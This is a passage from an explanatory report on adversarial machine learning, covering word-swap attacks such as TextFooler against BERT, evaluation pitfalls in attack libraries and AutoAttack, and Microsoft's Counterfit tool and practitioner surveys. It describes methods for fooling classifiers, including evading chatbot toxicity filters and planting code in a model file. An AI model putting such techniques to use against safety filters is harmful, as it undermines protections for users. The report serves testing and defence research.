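| charming | glamorous | Fails the sentence-similarity check |
| charming | delightful | 0.95 |
| charming | lovely | 0.91 |
| charming | cute | 0.64 |
| clever | cleverly | Fails the part-of-speech check |
| clever | sly | Fails the sentence-similarity check |
| clever | ingenious | 0.67 |
| clever | smart | 0.60 |
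| clever | crafty | 0.43 |

None of the replacements for "charming" changes the label, so the attack keeps "cute", which lowers the positive score most, and moves on to "clever". Replacing "clever" with "crafty" brings the positive score below one half, which changes the label to "negative". If several replacements had changed the label, the attack would have used the one that kept the text most similar to the original. The attack queries the classifier once for each of the six candidates that passed the checks, which brings the total to 23 queries.

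Real runs consider more candidates. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a language model that developers often adapt for classification, they needed an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words. Both figures are far below the tens of thousands that a label-only attack can need for one image, because this attack uses the classifier's scores. If a service returns only "positive" or "negative", deleting one word usually doesn't change the result, so the attack cannot rank the words.

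Much of TextFooler's effect comes from ranking the words to choose which ones to change. The attack cut BERT's accuracy on the short reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy was still 68.3%.

### How people judged the altered texts

Some readers would take "cute" and "crafty" as fainter praise than "charming" and "clever", so a lower score from the classifier might be correct. Jin and colleagues checked for this with human judges, who gave the original and altered versions of short film reviews the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1.

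*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) tested whether TextFooler and the genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) preserve the meaning of the text they change. For each attack and dataset, the researchers took 100 successful examples and paid ten online workers per example to rate whether the original meaning was preserved, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set for a valid example. They suspected that earlier surveys had overrated the attacks by asking about "similarity", because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words.

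An automatic checker also found more grammatical errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's, or 38% overall. Workers asked whether a short review was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In one example, the attack changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". This counted as a success because BERT changed its answer to "negative", even though that is a fair reading of "baffling".

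The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its constraints. Based on human ratings, they raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also added the grammar checker. The average meaning score rose to about 4, but the attack now rarely worked.

| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's settings | Success with stricter settings |
|---|---|---|
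| IMDB (long film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The word-similarity threshold caused most of the fall in the success rate. On the short film reviews, removing the threshold raised the rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%.

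### What a success rate means for text

Out of 1,000 short reviews that BERT classified correctly, TextFooler would fool the same model on about 866 with one set of thresholds and 106 with another. An image attack can only err by overstating a model's robustness, but a text attack with lenient constraints can also understate it, because some of the answers counted as failures are reasonable.

Lenient constraints can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. But when Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% with loose constraints and 12.0% to 10.6% with strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. For this reason, TextAttack's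 developers now advise users not to compare its recipes directly. A recipe's thresholds can also differ from those in the original paper. Jin and colleagues' paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, while TextAttack's version of the attack uses 0.5.

Researchers also use different totals to calculate the attack success rate. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides the number of correct answers that the attack overturns by the size of the whole test set, so a fall in accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% is a success rate of 74.5%. Dividing only by the texts that the model got right before the attack gives a rate of 87%.

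Later studies support the criticism of word swaps. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks, and identified 60.3% of the adversarial ones as computer-altered. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues estimated that between 96% and 99% of the attacks they analysed failed to preserve the meaning, and concluded that BERT is much more robust than the attack literature implies.

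Their title is overstated, because some failures still occur under the strict rules. In one, the stricter attack changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" in a review that told readers to buy the soundtrack instead, and BERT's prediction switched from negative to positive. The right constraints also depend on the attacker. A student trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone posting abuse can misspell words as long as readers understand them. A tester should therefore set the thresholds to suit the attacker and read a sample of the "successful" texts before reporting a percentage.

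### Training data, training and maintenance

TextAttack can also use its transformations and constraints for *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of existing examples to a training set. The user supplies a spreadsheet and chooses how many words to change and how many copies to make. In tests by Morris and colleagues, augmentation helped a small classifier most when it had very few training examples. The quality of the copies varies. In the package's own demonstration, "a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema" becomes "a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema" and keeps its positive label.

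The package also supports adversarial training, which the TextAttack paper tested on a small classifier of film-review sentences. The classifier's accuracy under TextFooler attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Results with BERT conflict. Jin and colleagues found that adding TextFooler's examples to the training data raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. The *Reevaluating* study averaged over five training runs, found no significant change, and suggested that the earlier gain might have been luck, since results varied widely between runs.

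Version 0.3.11 of TextAttack came out in August 2026, more than two years after the previous version, 0.3.10, which was on GitHub by May 2024. Its developers still describe the package as "alpha", meaning unfinished. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) notes TextAttack's limited support for attacks published after 2021, and only one recipe on the current list comes from a later paper. Releases before 0.2.15 reported too few queries, so comparing query counts with older work requires checking which version was used.

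### After the move to general language models

TextAttack's method depends on a known correct label and an original text whose meaning must be preserved. A chatbot's reply has no single correct label, and someone writing a jailbreak can use any wording that works. Most of the constraints therefore serve no purpose in attacks on chatbots, and the goal function is much harder to write because it has to evaluate free text. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that the field's problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since it moved from simple models to general ones.

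TextAttack 0.3.10 added a feature that rewords a prompt and collects a language model's answers to each version. In the package's example, the prompt asks for the sentiment of "This movie is great!", and the model answers "positive" to all three rewordings. The feature tests whether a model answers consistently, but the user has to judge the answers. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) describes using OpenAttack, a similar toolkit with 15 attacks, to alter the task descriptions given to models that write programs.

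Word swaps remain a standard test for classifiers, including some used in security. *RTD-Guard* (2026) tests a method for detecting adversarial text against four TextAttack attacks, including TextFooler and its stricter variant. *WADBERT* (2026) reports that a classifier that detects attacks on websites was 63% to 84% accurate under TextFooler and similar methods. Testers of such a classifier also have to check that the altered web request would still harm the website, because a similarity score doesn't measure this.

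Many chatbots also rely on a separate classifier to block toxic text, which an attacker may try to evade. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) combined a greedy word-swap search with two new goal functions to make toxic text pass as harmless. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues found that existing attacks on toxicity filters were slow and often produced invalid or ambiguous examples. They added automatic checks and human reviewers to remove those examples, then used the rest as a test.

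## How reliable the library attacks are

An attack on an image classifier that stops too early or contains a bug makes the model look more robust than it is. The software still finishes normally and reports a percentage, so the tester may not notice. Researchers have found such errors in published defences, in a platform built to compare defences, and in CleverHans, Foolbox and ART.

### The DEEPSEC platform

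In 2019, Ling and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at a major security conference. They had written their own versions of the attacks. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019), Carlini examined four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. On handwritten digits with an ε of 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. An attack that alters only a few pixels succeeded 76% of the time in DEEPSEC and 95% of the time in CleverHans.

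The design of the experiments also made the defences look better. Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples for an undefended model and used them to test defended ones, so none of the attacks targeted the defence being tested. They ranked defences by their average result over all attacks. If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy, the average is 60%, but a real attacker would use the third attack.

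DEEPSEC reported that its attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2. This should have raised suspicion even without an outside check, because every change that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one. Carlini also noted that CleverHans already had correct, open implementations of these attacks and of the defence, and that Ling and colleagues had not compared their code with them.

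### Fewer settings to get wrong

Even a correct implementation of PGD can fail if the user picks a poor step size or loss function. Croce and Hein introduced Auto-PGD (APGD) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). This version of PGD sets its own step size, and the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

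The usual loss causes trouble when a model is extremely confident. Suppose a model gives three labels the raw scores 2, 1 and 0, which convert to a probability of 67% for the first. Multiplying every score by 200 leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the first probability now differs from 1 by only about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot hold a value that small, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

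DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. It equals −0.5 for the scores 2, 1 and 0, and also for 400, 200 and 0.

*AutoAttack* combines four attacks with fixed settings. The first two are versions of APGD. One uses the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other targets nine wrong labels in turn using a targeted form of the new difference of logits ratio loss. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change that succeeds. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

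The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of three defences on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Defence | Originally reported | APGD, usual loss | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
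| A defence by Pang and colleagues | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

A tester who ran only APGD with the usual loss would have rated the third defence the best, although it gives no protection. For all but one of 49 models, AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight.

AutoAttack became a standard test, and *RobustBench* uses it for its leaderboard. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still runs it on 1,024 images per model. *Less is more* reports that shorter sequences of AutoAttack's attacks often do about as well as the full set with much less computation. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

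### Defences that need their own attack

A fixed set of attacks cannot account for how a new defence works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it.

The k-winners-take-all defence, for example, keeps only the largest activations in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient at any single point is useless. An attacker can smooth out these changes by averaging the gradient over many random points near the image. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) used 2,000 such points, ran the attack for longer and kept the best image it found. Robust accuracy fell from 67% to 9%, while the two versions of APGD they tried left it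 at 35% and 28%.

Another defence compresses each picture as a JPEG before classifying it. APGD cannot compute a gradient through the compression, so Pintor and colleagues first ran it on the model without compression and tested the resulting images on the full system, which still classified 51% to 70% of them correctly. They then wrote an attack that included the compression when computing the model's output but treated it as having no effect when computing the gradient. This attack reduced accuracy to 1%. ART's approximation for such defences works only if the user tells the library about the compression.

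*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen published defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks. Designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence and did not adapt it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

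That conclusion is too absolute. Yao and colleagues later built a tool that searches through combinations of losses and settings, and according to Pintor and colleagues it outperforms AutoAttack by some margin but needs much more computation. The search can only combine the parts it is given, so a person still has to notice when a defence contains a component the attack ignores.

### Attacks that fail without warning

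Pintor and colleagues also wanted testers to be able to detect a failed attack without already knowing the right answer. They described six failures and gave a check for each.

| What goes wrong | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or the software cannot compute it | Compute it on a few images | Approximate the component responsible |
| The gradient is too noisy to follow | Compare the loss at 100 points very close to the image | Average over many nearby points |
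| The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a different image | Look back through all the steps | Return the best image, not the last |
| The attack stops too early | See whether the loss was still improving in the last ten steps | Take more steps or larger ones |
| The attack fools a simplified copy of the system but not the real one | Try the images on both | Include the whole defence in the attack |
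| The attack gets stuck | Remove the limit on the change and see whether it still fails | Change the loss |

The third failure was a fault in the libraries. PGD in CleverHans 4.0.0, Foolbox 3.3.3, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks returned the image from the last step even if an image from an earlier step had fooled the model. In the original test of k-winners-take-all, this made the attack discard a successful example for 23% of the images. CleverHans has had no release since, so people who install it today get the affected code.

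The fourth failure can account for all of a defence's apparent robustness. One group measured 48% robust accuracy when it tested its model with only ten steps of PGD, but the figure fell to zero with 100 steps.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defences. All six triggered the last check, because the attack failed on some images even with no limit on how much it could change them. This makes the reported figures doubtful, but it doesn't show how far they would fall under a better attack. Passing all six checks also doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the checks detect only known failures.

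### One attack, several libraries

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of the libraries' attacks. It covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six libraries and from the inventors' own code. The targets were five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and four trained on ImageNet, some with defences and some without.

Each attack could call the network up to 2,000 times per image, counting both predictions and gradient computations. Counting both matters because one step of an attack may need two such calls or many more. AttackBench wraps the network in code that counts the calls and, after the limit, returns only correct predictions and zero gradients. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, so a library that returns its last image instead of its best one scores no worse in this test. Apart from adjustments to fit the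 limit, the attacks ran with their default settings.

#### The optimality score

The score measures how close an attack comes to the best result from any tested attack. For each image, AttackBench takes the smallest successful change that any attack found. These changes give a curve of robust accuracy against budget, which serves as the reference.

Suppose a network classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack found are 1, 2, 3 and 4 brightness steps. The attack being scored needs 1, 3 and 4 steps for the first three images and fails on the fourth.

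| Budget (brightness steps) | Robust accuracy, best of all attacks | Robust accuracy, attack being scored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 0% | 25% |

The area under the reference curve, from 0 to 4, is 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.5. The area under the other curve is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 3. An attack that never succeeded would leave accuracy at 100% throughout, for an area of 4. The score is therefore

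(4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5) ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

AttackBench averages this score over all the networks for a dataset. A score of 100% would mean that no other attack found a smaller change for any image. There might still be smaller changes that every tested attack missed.

#### What the comparison found

Versions of the same attack could score very differently. On CIFAR-10, the inventors' code for APGD scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a summary of the benchmark, attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib, a library that also includes the attack. In the detailed results, however, AdvLib's version averaged about 81%, still about three times ART's score.

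These figures apply when the attacker tries to minimise the sum of the changes to all pixel values. When size is measured instead as the largest change to any one value, as in most of the examples above, ART's APGD scored 77.5% and the inventors' version scored 97.5%. ART's plain PGD did better, averaging about 88% against 91% for Foolbox's. The poor result for one attack is therefore weak evidence about the rest of the library.

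Cinà and colleagues traced ART's low score to restarts. ART's APGD starts from five random points by default, while the other two versions start from one. The benchmark repeats a fixed-budget attack with different budgets to find the smallest that works. The extra restarts used up the permitted calls before ART could try small budgets. A tester who needs only one budget and sets no limit on calls would mostly lose time, and the restarts might find more adversarial examples.

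Other differences had other causes:

- **Loss function.** On ImageNet, AdvLib's APGD scored 97% and the inventors' own code 39.1%, with size again meaning the largest change to any value. The inventors' version used the usual loss by default and AdvLib's used the newer one.
- **Extra computation.** Some versions of two attacks computed the gradients of two scores separately instead of computing the gradient of their difference, which doubled the cost.
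- **Crashes.** One attack in Foolbox tried to access data outside the valid range. The inventors' code for another attack crashed unless every starting image already fooled the model.
- **Label errors.** In Torchattacks, DeepFool failed on a batch if any label equalled the number of classes, because the numbering starts at zero.

Torchattacks' version of APGD failed silently when it processed images in batches, which is worse than a crash because a tester can miss it. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 network, it made one prediction per image, computed no gradients and stopped, with a success rate of 5.2%. Those successes can only be images that the network already misclassified. The same attack had a success rate of 98.5% when it processed images one at a time. A tester who believed the batch result would conclude that the undefended network had a robust accuracy of almost 95%.

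The AttackBench team was not neutral, because Rony and Ben Ayed also wrote AdvLib and team members invented several of the highest-ranked attacks. However, the team published its code and results, and anyone can confirm the differences in restarts and loss functions by checking the libraries.

#### Has ART changed?

Since the comparison, ART 1.19.0 has added another gradient-based attack and let users choose how many processes AutoAttack runs in parallel, according to NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.19.0*. The notes for 1.20.0 that NewReleases reproduces list no bug fixes and no change to APGD, so testers should set the number of restarts themselves instead of assuming that the default has changed.

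### What open code makes possible

Researchers found these faults because the code was public. Carlini could run DEEPSEC's FGSM and compare it with another version, and Pintor and colleagues could identify the exact files that returned the wrong image. A security company's private attack scripts may contain the same mistakes, but outsiders cannot check them. Maintainers also fix errors in the attacks. Older ART release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, list corrections to how the library picks random points and to one attack's learning rate.

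Many of the weak results come from defaults that a careful user can change. Torchattacks' source code sets APGD to ten steps by default, whereas AutoAttack uses 100, and the user can raise the number with a single argument. But a security tester who has never studied these attacks has no reason to suspect the default. Changing a setting also won't fix a version of PGD that returns the wrong image. Even when maintainers fix a bug, many users don't get the fix. According to pepy.tech, only 62.8% of ART's downloads over a recent quarter were of the latest version.

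### Checks before trusting a result

A tester can catch most of the known faults with a few extra runs on a small sample of images:

1. Attack an ordinary, undefended model first. With a typical budget, a strong white-box attack should bring its accuracy close to zero. If it doesn't, the fault is probably in the attack or its settings.
2. Raise the budget in stages to the full range of pixel values. Robust accuracy should never rise, and it should end at zero.
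3. Take ten times as many steps, and try several step sizes. If accuracy keeps falling, the first run was too short.
4. Save the image at every step and test whether any of them fooled the model, not only the last.
5. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack. If it succeeds more often than PGD, the gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench flags results for this reason.
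6. Repeat the test with a second loss function and with another library's version of the attack. Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it, and don't average the success rates.
7. List everything that happens to an image between the attacker and the final decision, including compression, random changes and any filter that rejects suspicious inputs. If the attack leaves out one of these, add it or write an attack that targets it.

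## Counterfit and the first attempt to reach security testers

By 2020, a security tester could download CleverHans, Foolbox, ART or TextAttack for free, but had to program a machine-learning experiment to use any of them. In May 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a command-line program that security staff could run without knowing how the attacks work. Microsoft justified the release with its own survey of 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

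### The survey of 28 organisations

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of machine-learning models and the person responsible for securing infrastructure at each of 28 organisations. At some organisations, one person did both jobs. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 were in especially security-sensitive fields, such as banking, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. None were start-ups, and most had their headquarters in the United States or Europe. Kumar and colleagues chose only organisations with fairly mature machine-learning projects, so a random sample of companies would probably have been even less prepared.

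The figure of 25 out of 28 comes from the paper's introduction. The results section gives 22 out of 25 because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. The 25 in the introduction seems to include those three as lacking tools. The proportions are almost the same, at 89% and 88%.

It is less clear what the interviewees meant by "tools". Kumar and colleagues mention CleverHans and ART as ways to test a model, so suitable software already existed. But only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks because large companies had published them.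 Besides software, an organisation in this position needs training and someone whose job is to test the models.

### A session with Counterfit

Counterfit takes its attacks from other projects. Most of its image and table attacks come from ART, its text attacks come from TextAttack, and the image-editing library AugLy adds ordinary changes such as blurring and cropping. Microsoft's *Counterfit* page on GitHub lists seven practice targets and the attacks that fit each type of data.

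| Type of data | Practice targets | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A classifier of film reviews | 19 |
| Images | Two classifiers of handwritten digits, one of satellite pictures | 50, of which 31 are ordinary edits |
| Tables | A fraud detector, two versions of a pole-balancing task | 13 |

The tester starts the program in a terminal and lists the available targets and attacks. The same steps also work from a short Python script, and the project's example attacks the fraud detector:

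1. *Load the target.* This makes the model available to Counterfit, together with sample records to attack and the code that queries it.
2. *Pick an attack that suits the data.* The example uses HopSkipJump, ART's label-only attack, which accepts images and tables but not text. It could not attack the film-review classifier.
3. *Run the attack.* ART decides which altered records to try, and Counterfit sends them to the model and returns the predictions to ART.
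4. *Read the results.* Counterfit logs the attacks on each target, so that the data scientists who built the model can study how it failed.

Suppose a tester reads in the log that the model flagged a $940 payment as fraud, and that the attack got it accepted by lowering the amount to $910 and raising the account's age from 20 days to 31. A thief could make both changes by spending a little less and waiting 11 days, so the tester should report the weakness. A change to the cardholder's payment history would matter less, because a thief, like the loan applicant, cannot alter past records.

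The tester can also run a vulnerability scan, for which Microsoft suggested using default settings, random settings or settings chosen by hand. The defaults are easiest for someone new to the subject, but Counterfit inherits the faults of the libraries it is built on. For example, TextFooler's limits on meaning are loose, so the scan counts some reasonable answers as failures of the model. Random settings help a little, because one bad value no longer determines the whole result.

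### What the tester still had to write

Counterfit's practice targets work immediately because Microsoft wrote the code that connects them to the tool. For a company's own model, the tester has to write that code in Python. The code must specify the input format and the possible labels, load sample inputs, and include a function that sends an input to the model and converts the reply into the numbers the attack uses.

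That function can be hard to write. Suppose the target is an image-moderation service that accepts JPEG files and returns "allowed" or "blocked". The attack produces a grid of pixel values, so the function has to convert the grid to a file, add the access key, send the request and wait if the service limits the number of requests. JPEG compression also rounds off small changes to the pixels, which may be the changes the attack is testing. If the service also accepts a format that preserves exact values, the tester may get a different result with it. The service returns no probabilities, so the function has to report "blocked" as 1 and "allowed" as 0, and attacks that depend on gradual changes in a score will fail.

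The comparison with Metasploit doesn't hold for setup. A Metasploit attack exploits a known bug in a product that thousands of companies have installed, so the user mostly needs to enter the address of the machine. A company's fraud model has its own inputs and reply format, which the tester has to describe before running the first attack.

The tester also had to know which attacks could run with the access they had. Microsoft presented Counterfit as working with any type of model, wherever it is hosted, which is fair for black-box attacks such as HopSkipJump. But Counterfit also includes PGD and HotFlip, which need the model's gradients and so cannot run against a service that returns only outputs.

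The survey used to justify Counterfit found more demand for protection against attacks that the tool did not run than against those it did. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt each organisation most, ten chose poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. Counterfit's first release concentrated on adversarial examples, and the project's page still lists no poisoning attack. A practical reason is that a poisoning test requires changing the training data and retraining the model, which a tester who can only send queries cannot do.

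### How Microsoft promoted it

Microsoft published Counterfit on 3 May 2021, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021). Help Net Security's *Counterfit* attributes the announcement to Will Pearce and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft. Kumar was also the first author of the survey, and so helped measure the shortage of tools and then launch one meant to address it. That is a reason to look for evidence from outside Microsoft, though it doesn't make the survey wrong.

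The announcement said that Microsoft's red team routinely used Counterfit to repeat known attack techniques against its own AI services, and that some Microsoft developers were also trying the tool on models before release. Microsoft is well placed to know how its own staff used Counterfit, but this is evidence of use at only one company, which had written the tool for its own needs.

Microsoft also said that large companies, small businesses and government bodies had tried Counterfit on their own models. It quoted one outsider, Matilda Rhode, a cybersecurity researcher at the aircraft maker Airbus. Rhode welcomed the release of open-source tools for security practitioners and called it a sign that the industry was taking the problem seriously. Her comment did not describe a test at Airbus or a weakness Counterfit had found there. She also raised the question of when an attacker who has found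 a successful change to a model's input numbers can make that change in the real world, which applies to the fraud example too.

#### The December 2021 update

Seven months later, Microsoft expanded the tool with attacks that could copy a model or reveal facts about its training data, and made it easier for developers to connect other attack libraries. Microsoft also announced support for web pages and Windows programs as inputs, although the project's current page lists only text, images and tables. Attacking a program file is harder than attacking a picture, because the altered file still has to run.

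The same announcement introduced a framework for assessing the security risks of AI systems. It covers data collection and processing, model deployment, and backup and recovery plans. For each stage, it lists threats and recommended practices that an organisation can compare with its own. Microsoft warned that relying too much on academic attacks to secure a model "oversimplifies the problem in practice". Counterfit consists almost entirely of such attacks, so Microsoft was by then presenting it as one part of a wider assessment. A security engineer at Boston Consulting Group praised the framework but did not mention Counterfit in the quoted comment.

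Microsoft made its strongest claim of wide use in this announcement, saying that organisations of all sizes, from start-ups to governments, had "heavily downloaded and explored" Counterfit. The company did not give the number of downloads or name any organisation that used the tool routinely.

Microsoft also pointed to its Machine Learning Evasion Competition, an annual contest in which security professionals attack and defend AI systems. The company reported that the numbers of participants and techniques had both doubled in a year. This growth shows that more people wanted to learn these skills, but it is weak evidence that security teams were using Counterfit. Microsoft did not report how many entrants had used the tool, and people who enter a contest may not run such tests at work.

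#### The link with MITRE

In 2023, Microsoft announced a way to run Counterfit from CALDERA, a program that many security teams already had. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains CALDERA, which imitates intruders on a company's network. Counterfit became part of Arsenal, a new CALDERA plug-in. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems that grew out of an earlier list it had compiled with Microsoft. A tester could look up a technique in ATLAS, then combine an ordinary intrusion with an attack on a model in one CALDERA exercise. A MITRE vice-president, Doug Robbins, said testers would be able to use tools "they already know and love".

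This solved part of the problem reported in the 2020 survey, since testers would no longer have to learn a separate program. They would still have to write the code that connects Counterfit to their model. The announcement gave no figures for how many CALDERA users had run an attack on a model.

The rest of the announcement weakened the case for Counterfit. Microsoft's AI red team described an exercise in which it had played an attacker who knew traditional hacking but nothing about attacking AI. The team examined the effects of poor encryption, badly configured workspaces and storage that too many people could open. It also hid malicious code in a model file, using a feature of the Keras framework that lets developers add their own calculations to a model. Anyone who loaded the file would have run the code. Microsoft called it a misconception that attacks on AI require "exotic algorithms",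 but Counterfit had been built to deliver algorithms of that kind. A security team with a few days for an assessment could reasonably decide to check storage permissions first.

### What studies of practitioners found

Researchers outside Microsoft published several studies of machine-learning practitioners between 2021 and 2023. Most participants built models and were not professional security testers, so the results are only indirect evidence about Counterfit's intended users, though they are better evidence about whether developers were attacking their own models.

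*I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey that ran from July to October 2020, before Counterfit came out. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished, and 83 remained after the researchers removed the students. The questionnaire listed eight Python libraries for privacy and security, including CleverHans, Foolbox, ART and a similar library called AdverTorch. The researchers described the share of participants who had used each one as "remarkably low". Only about half had heard of the best-known library, TensorFlow Privacy, which protects training data. The participants were unpaid volunteers who knew the survey was about security and privacy, so practitioners in general may have used the libraries even less.

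The paper also reports that 10% to 20% of participants had carried out attacks, for example to test a defence. However, the questionnaire asked whether they had taken measures against each attack, and someone who had only restricted access to a model could truthfully answer yes. The figure therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people tested their models.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and small companies and asked them to draw their systems. Participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. One might begin a sentence about adversarial examples and end it with cryptographic keys. They also tended to think about data, models and other software as a chain, whereas most research deals with one model in isolation. Counterfit,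 too, treats the model in isolation, because each of its attacks needs a single target that accepts an input and returns an answer. Bieringer and colleagues still saw a need for tools to help practitioners evaluate their systems.

The largest of these studies, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), surveyed 139 practitioners. Some came from online groups, including the one for ART's users, which probably raised the share who knew about attacks. Even so, only 29% reported knowledge of the subject. When asked whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, 17% said yes, but only five participants described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five described self-driving cars that had misread images, and doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Half of all participants thought an attack in the coming year was unlikely,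 which gave them little reason to spend time on testing.

Grosse and colleagues also asked which protective measures each organisation used, and listed "security testing" as an option. They published an analysis of how many measures organisations had in place, but not the share that selected security testing. The closest result is a comment from one participant who had seen poisoning and adversarial examples in a penetration test. As in Microsoft's survey, participants rated poisoning as the most relevant threat, although the questionnaire asked about poisoning first and participants may have tired by the later questions.

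The clearest finding on testing comes from *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), for which Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each. They recruited participants on Upwork, a freelancing website, without mentioning security, so people interested in the topic had no special reason to apply. Only one of the 21 had deliberately tested a model against attacks. None knew of any toolkit for doing this, and nearly half had not heard of this kind of attack before the interview. Because the sample is so small, the true share of practitioners who test could easily be several times higher than one in 21, but it would still be a small minority.

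Some participants did try to break their models. One would invite colleagues to enter any input they liked and promise a treat to whoever made the model fail. Such tests catch failures caused by negative numbers and odd formats, but a person typing inputs is unlikely to find the combination of tiny changes that an attack can compute from the model's gradients.

Mink and colleagues also asked why practitioners did so little. Many had no time for it, and their clients did not ask for it. Responsibility was often unclear because data scientists expected the security team to protect the models, but the security team worked on networks and access rights. A participant at a bank said that the two groups had never worked together on a project. The only participant with a dedicated team for these attacks, a defence contractor, estimated that the necessary experts would cost millions of dollars a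 year.

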